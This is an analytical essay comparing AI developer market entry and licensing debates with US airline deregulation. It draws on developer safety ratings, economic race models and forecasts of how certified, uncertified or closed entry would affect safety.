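Nobody keeps a list of AI developers comparable to Jordan's list of airlines, because no agency collects reports from every developer. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders in the United States and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models. It lists DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese developers.

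At least six well-known developers have entered since the start of 2023: Mistral AI, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in 2023, Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The true number is certainly higher, especially in China. Over the same period, at least five young developers lost their independence or much of their staff.

| Developer | Founded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
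| MosaicML | 2021 | The data company Databricks bought it in July 2023 |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Amazon hired its chief executive and other staff in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google hired its two founders and other staff in August 2024 |
| xAI | 2023 | It became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 |

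Only MosaicML and xAI stopped being separate firms, which is how airline studies usually define exit. The other three kept operating, and in each case the larger company paid to license their technology. Inflection stopped trying to compete at the frontier and turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Counting it as a survivor would be misleading, because it kept its name but lost essential staff.

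Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger in 2024, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor. Regulators elsewhere may find it harder to review a deal in which one company formally buys only a license.

xAI's exit is also debatable. Its models survive under SpaceX, and the merged company is much better funded than most newcomers. Duball lists xAI as a party to the White House accord in September, while Stan lists SpaceX, although both mean the same developer.

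These lists are too short and too weighted toward well-known companies to give a failure rate. They leave out small developers that quietly stopped training models. Many airlines were liquidated, but none of the five companies in the table was, perhaps because larger companies wanted their staff before the money ran out.

### The argument over licensing

In 2023, several prominent people wanted to make entry harder. OpenAI supported licenses for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS. In May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

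Critics replied that licenses would protect the companies that already had powerful models. If licensing a model cost $5 million, that would be 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 25 percent for one that earns $20 million. An agency would also need advice from people who understood the technology, most of whom worked for the leading developers. Developers who publish their weights also worried that they might be unable to promise what a license required, because they can't control what others do with a model after downloading it.

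The CAB's record partly supports this objection, because the Board kept new trunk airlines out for forty years. But the Board decided whether a new airline was needed, while supporters of AI licensing mostly wanted licenses to depend on whether a model was safe. That is closer to the FAA's job, and dozens of airlines entered after 1978 even though they all needed FAA certification. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as California does for some of its requirements. And not all the established companies wanted licensing. Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators.

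The comparison with the FAA is imperfect because the agency certifies airlines against detailed standards that it developed over decades, while governments still disagree about how to test an AI model and who should do it. CSIS reports that legislators put outside evaluations into both the California and New York bills, then removed them. Without a settled standard, a licensing agency would have to use its own judgment, and established companies would have more opportunity to influence it.

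Support for licensing then faded. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed and that those closer to what developers already did became law.

Mythos revived the idea in April 2026. Anthropic restricted the model's release because it could find thousands of software flaws by itself, and senior officials began to discuss approving frontier models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The June order rejected mandatory licensing, but Congress is considering other ways to control releases. The Great American AI Act would license auditors instead of developers. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft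 would let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Senators had not published the text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

A developer that needs a license must wait for officials to approve a release, whereas under the Senate draft, as Stan describes it, a developer could apparently go ahead unless officials blocked the release. Congress moved airlines toward the second arrangement in 1978, when it made opponents prove that a new service would be against the public interest. That change loosened federal control of airlines, but the Senate draft would add control over AI developers, since no federal statute written for AI currently lets officials stop a release.

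## What a change in entry rules would do to AI developers

A government that wanted to repeat the 1978 Act for AI would find little to repeal, because no AI regulator resembles the CAB. When Washington asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit access to new models in mid-2026, it was worried about what the models could do, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #77*. It was not deciding whether the market needed another developer. Entry rules could still change in three ways:

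- Certified entry: the government makes it easier to start, for example by giving newcomers cheap computing power, and every developer of highly capable models must pass a safety inspection before release.
- Uncertified entry: newcomers get the same help, but nobody inspects them.
- Closed entry: developers need a new license, and officials issue only a few.

Certified entry is closest to what happened to airlines. But the FAA had already existed for twenty years when the CAB lost control of routes, whereas a government would now have to build an AI safety agency while it opened the market.

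The argument that easier entry would affect AI developers as it affected airlines has several steps. More developers enter the market. The newcomers have less money and experience, so their safety margin, the amount by which they exceed the legal minimum, is smaller. Established developers reduce their own safety margins to compete, or use their distribution to keep customers. Most newcomers then fail or sell out, and the few that survive are at least as safe as the companies that preceded them. Any one of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right, and not all of them held for airlines.

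### More developers, not always poorer ones

The CAB had kept new airlines out by law, so dozens appeared once the law changed. AI laws keep out few companies, so repealing them would probably add few. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that a panel of experts wrote for governments, names the cost of training as the most notable barrier. It adds that start-ups often try to overcome this barrier by partnering with a larger company or selling themselves to one. Public computing centers or more published model weights would therefore bring in more developers than repealing disclosure rules.

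AI newcomers don't always lack money or experience either. Thinking Machines Lab had $2 billion before it had a product. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, much as People Express's founders came from an established airline. But a company can have plenty of money and spend little of it on safety. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

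### Safety ratings of newer and older developers

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. A score of 4.0 is an A and zero is an F. The table adds the year each company began.

| Developer | Founded | Score | Grade | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
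|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | No | No |

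The three newest developers have the three lowest scores, averaging 0.48 compared with 1.67 for the other six. If age had no bearing on the scores, the chance of the three newest ranking lowest would be 1 in 84.

The pattern is weaker than that figure suggests. In the previous edition xAI ranked fourth, two places above Meta, so the pattern depends on one company's recent fall. Anthropic has the highest score, although it is the youngest of the six developers other than xAI. A developer's nationality is a better predictor than its age of whether it has published a safety framework. All five American-owned developers have published one, and the Chinese and European developers have not. Some of this difference may be due to California law, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

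The four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey also have the four lowest scores. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators, and reviewers had less information about those four. The institute admits that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one.

The gap is clearer in testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for assessing risks, partly because they let outsiders test their models. Meta received a D+, and the other five got a D- or an F. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, while DeepSeek and Mistral offered almost nothing to assess. But none of the nine, even the leaders, ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm, and hardly any had a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model widely for some time before outside testing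 finished.

The index also has several limitations. It relies on companies' own statements, which the institute cannot verify, and provides little information about how well they protect their model weights from theft. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing about which risks matter. The institute mainly chose developers that had reached the frontier, which leaves out newcomers that failed or stayed small. A study that chose new airlines the same way would have included People Express and left out most of the others.

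Above all, the index mostly measures effort. Meta scored higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but lower in the section on current harms, which comes closest to measuring results. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, which tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. This comes closer to measuring results, but a company whose model refuses well can still guard it badly.

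### Whether competition rewards carelessness

Newcomers might take less care because they have less reputation to lose. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues modeled this in 2025. In their analysis, an established developer's reputation suffers more than a newcomer's if its AI behaves badly. The newcomer can then enter with much less training data, because it doesn't have to make its AI as safe.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for companies that build products on someone else's AI model. Several travel agencies, for example, might use the same AI model in their chatbots. Bad legal advice from a chatbot costs an agency money, so an agency that prevents such errors gains an advantage over its rivals. In Tsoy's economic model, competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. The developer that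 supplies the AI model may invest too little, because part of the benefit goes to its customers.

Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Together, the two models suggest that competition is most likely to improve safety when the company that skimps on safety also pays for the damage. An airline that crashed a plane lost at least some of its own money and customers, though Rose's figures suggest the penalty was often small.

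### How established developers respond

If established airlines cut back on safety when newcomers arrived, the effect was too small to show clearly in the accident record. There is more direct evidence that AI developers have retreated on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now say their decision would depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

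It is much less clear that newcomers caused the retreat. The leading developers compete mainly with one another, and a company might abandon a pledge because keeping it became inconvenient as the company's models improved. A pledge that weakened soon after a newcomer caught up would be better evidence. Established developers can also protect themselves without weakening their safety practices, since Google and Meta can offer a new model to the billions of users they already have.

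Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support slowing down if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, verifiably did the same. No company has offered to slow down first. Companies would behave this way if each preferred a slower race but feared losing it, though the promise is also easy to make if nobody expects the conditions to be met.

### Who survives a shakeout

A shakeout among AI developers has probably begun, since larger companies have already absorbed several young developers or hired away their staff. It may leave more survivors than the airline shakeout did. American law keeps foreign airlines off domestic routes, but a developer in Paris or Hangzhou can publish a model that Americans download the same day. Governments may also keep a national developer in business for reasons largely unrelated to profit.

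The AI developers that survived would not necessarily be the safest. There is little sign that the market drove out dangerous airlines. People Express had no passenger deaths in Higgins's data but disappeared, while ValuJet survived its crash by merging with AirTran.

If only a few large developers survive, they might grow careless. The *International AI Safety Report* raises the possibility that companies take more risks once society depends on them too much to let them fail, but it calls the evidence mixed.

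### A race with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how the number of competitors affects risk. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by chance, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

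The range of capability, μ, also matters because it determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. So does enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. It runs from 0, where the team considers a rival's success as good as its own, to 1, where it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both numbers are 1, that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that two teams have each chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half of the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The two cancel out, so neither team wants to change, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

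With five teams, the gain from cutting safety is the same, but each team would have won only a fifth of the time, so it has little reason to worry about what would happen if it won. The loss from cutting safety is therefore just 0.002. The teams keep cutting until their safety is down to 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. For n teams, the risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative.

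The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, the risk is zero with two teams and 60 percent with five. More teams can make the race safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With enmity at 0.5 and a capability range of 5, the calculated risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

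Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team draws its capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to lead as anyone else. Real newcomers usually start behind. The version of the model in which all teams know each other's capabilities is more useful here, because the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team, divided by enmity. If the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. A newcomer with a capability of 0.3 does not change this, but one with a capability of 0.8 reduces both the lead and the leader's safety to 0.1.

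On this account, a hundred small developers far behind the frontier would matter less than one just behind it. Published weights and distillation help companies catch up, so they could be more dangerous than one would expect from the number of newcomers.

The risk in this model can also be lowered without restricting entry. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. The pledge makes losing matter less, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. Suppose five teams know one another's capabilities, μ and e are still 1, the winner gives away half of the prize, and the teams value the donations as highly as their own profits. The paper's formula then gives a risk of 67 percent instead of 83 percent.

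### When companies copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which companies tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, instead of calculating their best response to one another. Some companies always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely but become unsafe if a rival is. Unsafe companies work faster and spend nothing on precautions, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

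Suppose the prize is 100, and an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 percent chance of a setback that loses it the prize. Two safe companies share the prize and average 50 each. An unsafe company always beats a safe one. Its prize counts as 150 because it finishes sooner, but it keeps the prize only 40 percent of the time, so it averages 60. Two unsafe companies average 30 each. These figures leave out the much smaller amounts that companies earn along the way.

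| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe company earns | 50 | 0 |
| An unsafe company earns | 60 | 30 |

Everyone would be better off if all companies were safe, which yields 50 rather than 30. But a company earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so unsafe development spreads. At this speed advantage, the companies' incentives conflict with the common good when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the companies earn more on average if they all take the risk. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads without regulation.

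With five companies in each race, the upper limit rises from 78 to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe company that wins. More competitors therefore widen the range in which companies need rules to keep them safe.

Han and colleagues also considered long races, in which earnings along the way matter more than the final prize. Safe strategies do much better in these races, and the chance of getting caught matters more than speed. In a short race, getting caught barely matters, because an unsafe company loses only one round's earnings and can still win the prize. An AI inspector who could fine a developer but not stop a release would have a similarly small effect.

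The model includes only the companies' own gains and losses, so it understates the case for safety if a disaster would also hurt the public. This is also a reason to be cautious about its conclusion that regulation can do harm when risks are low.

### Newer models and an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game in pairs. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they went on to win or tie. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

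The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later look at the data, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment was not designed to test either pattern, so another experiment should check them. Each race had only two players, so the results also can't show what happens when a third enters.

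*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but language models make the decisions. The models tended toward extreme strategies and varied less than people did, so they are a doubtful substitute for company executives.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the most direct successor to the 2013 model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In its model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and the danger rises.

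When more than a critical number of companies compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster that someone else caused, so it may as well try to win. The critical number also determines whether giving each company more resources makes AGI more or less dangerous. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

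In the model, the risk depends on who enters as well as how many do. A publicly funded developer that put safety first could reduce the risk, partly by encouraging its rivals to slow down.

All of these models assume a trade-off between speed and safety, and most give the winner a large prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that AI development need not be a winner-takes-all race and that the models leave out its social setting. Developers could share safety tests, for example. The philosopher Toby Ord also doubts that companies would race to the bottom. According to a summary of Ord's unpublished paper *AI races*, they would all do better under an agreement, even one that picked at random who drops out. But many races happen even though an agreement would be better for everyone, so a lot depends on whether companies can check that their rivals are keeping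 their promises.

None of the models uses data on what AI developers spend on safety. They are useful for working out which conditions would make entry dangerous, but their percentages describe hypothetical races.

### Where AI differs from airlines

After 1978, new airlines flew aircraft that other companies had designed and the FAA had already certified. They could hire pilots trained under established rules and buy maintenance manuals with the planes. The Act did not bring in a wave of inexperienced jet designers. An AI developer designs the model and often runs it as well, so in some ways it is more like the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas than the airline People Express. Companies that build products on other developers' models are closer to airlines.

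Researchers could also count accidents and flights in aviation, though even GAO's figures did not establish whether new airlines were more dangerous. AI has no agreed unit of use comparable to a flight, and people often disagree about whether a model caused a particular harm. For example, families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they say chatbots encouraged. Nobody could reliably tell from the available figures if new AI developers were twice as dangerous as old ones.

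A plane crash mostly harms the people on board, so small airlines added little to the total risk. Many AI harms, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users. But a biological weapon made with a model's help could kill millions even if the model's developer had few customers.

Suppose ten established developers each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing such a disaster, and a newcomer with 1 percent of the users has a 1 percent chance. The newcomer doubles the total risk, from about 1 percent a year to about 2 percent. If harm were proportional to the number of users, the newcomer would raise the total by only about 9 percent. The example assumes the newcomer's model is capable enough to cause a disaster. Most small developers' models probably aren't today, but better training methods will make such models cheaper to develop.

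A shakeout also removes dangerous airlines more completely than it removes dangerous AI models. When an airline closed, its planes stayed on the ground until a certified carrier took them over. If an AI developer has published its model's weights, people can keep using and modifying their copies after the company is gone, and nobody is left to fix newly discovered flaws. A model that runs only on the developer's computers disappears when the company shuts it down, unless a buyer keeps it running.

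### Whether aviation is a useful guide

The *International AI Safety Report* draws a limited comparison with early airlines, which had high fixed costs and thin profit margins. Some of them cut corners on safety to keep fares low. According to the report, the same conditions exist in the market for general-purpose AI, but direct studies of AI companies' safety spending are lacking, and an unsafe model could damage a company's reputation. Rose's work on airline profits and accidents modestly supports the point about thin margins.

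Will Hunt argued for a different lesson in a 2020 study for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Hunt interviewed experts on the use of AI in aviation and found little evidence of a race to the bottom. Companies were adopting AI slowly, in part because of the industry's strict safety rules. Aviation is therefore a good example of what strong regulation can do, but it offers little evidence about how companies behave without it.

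Other researchers doubt that aviation's methods would work for general-purpose models at all. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in 2023 that engineers can assess a system's safety only after they define where and how people will use it. An airliner has a known range of speeds, altitudes and loads, but a general-purpose model has no such limits. In a related argument in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, a polite email can be part of a fraud, and the model that writes it has no way to detect this.

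These objections are stronger against certifying that a model is safe than against inspecting its developer, as the FAA inspects airlines. Inspectors could check whether a developer protects its weights, tests for specific dangers and can withdraw a model quickly, without predicting everything people might do with it. But they would still have to decide which tests were good enough, without a record like the decades of crashes the FAA could learn from.

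### What each change would probably do

Under certified entry, the airline record should be a reasonable guide to how the companies would fare. The number of developers would rise, and most of the newcomers would close or sell out within ten years. Inspectors would find more violations at new developers than at old ones, as they did at new jet airlines in the early 1990s. Severe incidents would probably not become much more common if inspectors could stop a release and the government hired enough of them to keep up. Hiring enough inspectors is the harder condition to meet, since the FAA failed to keep up with ValuJet even after decades of inspecting airlines.

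This forecast would be wrong if certified newcomers caused severe incidents at several times the rate of established developers with equally capable models. It would also be wrong if hardly any new developers entered even when computing power was cheap, since the certificate itself might then have become the barrier.

Letting AI developers enter the market without certification would probably raise the risk of severe harm by a larger percentage than the newcomers' market share. Most of the increase would come from newcomers that got close to the frontier and from the leaders' response to them. The airline record is not evidence that uncertified entry is safe, because the FAA never stopped certifying new carriers. This forecast is less certain than the one for certified entry because it relies more on race models and a handful of ratings.

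A few years without a disaster would not disprove the forecast. If the yearly risk rose from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of five years without one would fall only from 95 to 90 percent. Developers' behavior would be a better test. The forecast would look wrong if new developers near the frontier tested their models as thoroughly as older ones, and if the leaders kept or strengthened their commitments as more rivals caught up. Lawsuits or insurers might push developers to do this even without a certificate.

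Closing entry would mean fewer developers and higher prices, but it wouldn't stop the license holders from racing one another. Airlines under the CAB competed by adding flights, and AI companies with protected profits could similarly compete by paying for bigger training runs. In the worked example from the 2013 model, the risk of disaster was 50 percent even with two teams.

Closing entry could still reduce the risk somewhat by preventing close followers, especially if the license also set safety conditions. The benefit would shrink if foreign developers caught up, and the license could not recall weights that companies had already published. This forecast would be too pessimistic if license holders slowed down and moved money into safety without any further rule, in which case Dziuda's case for fewer, better-funded developers would look much stronger. It would be too optimistic if unlicensed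 developers abroad reached the frontier within a year or two, because the license would have done little except protect the incumbents' profits.
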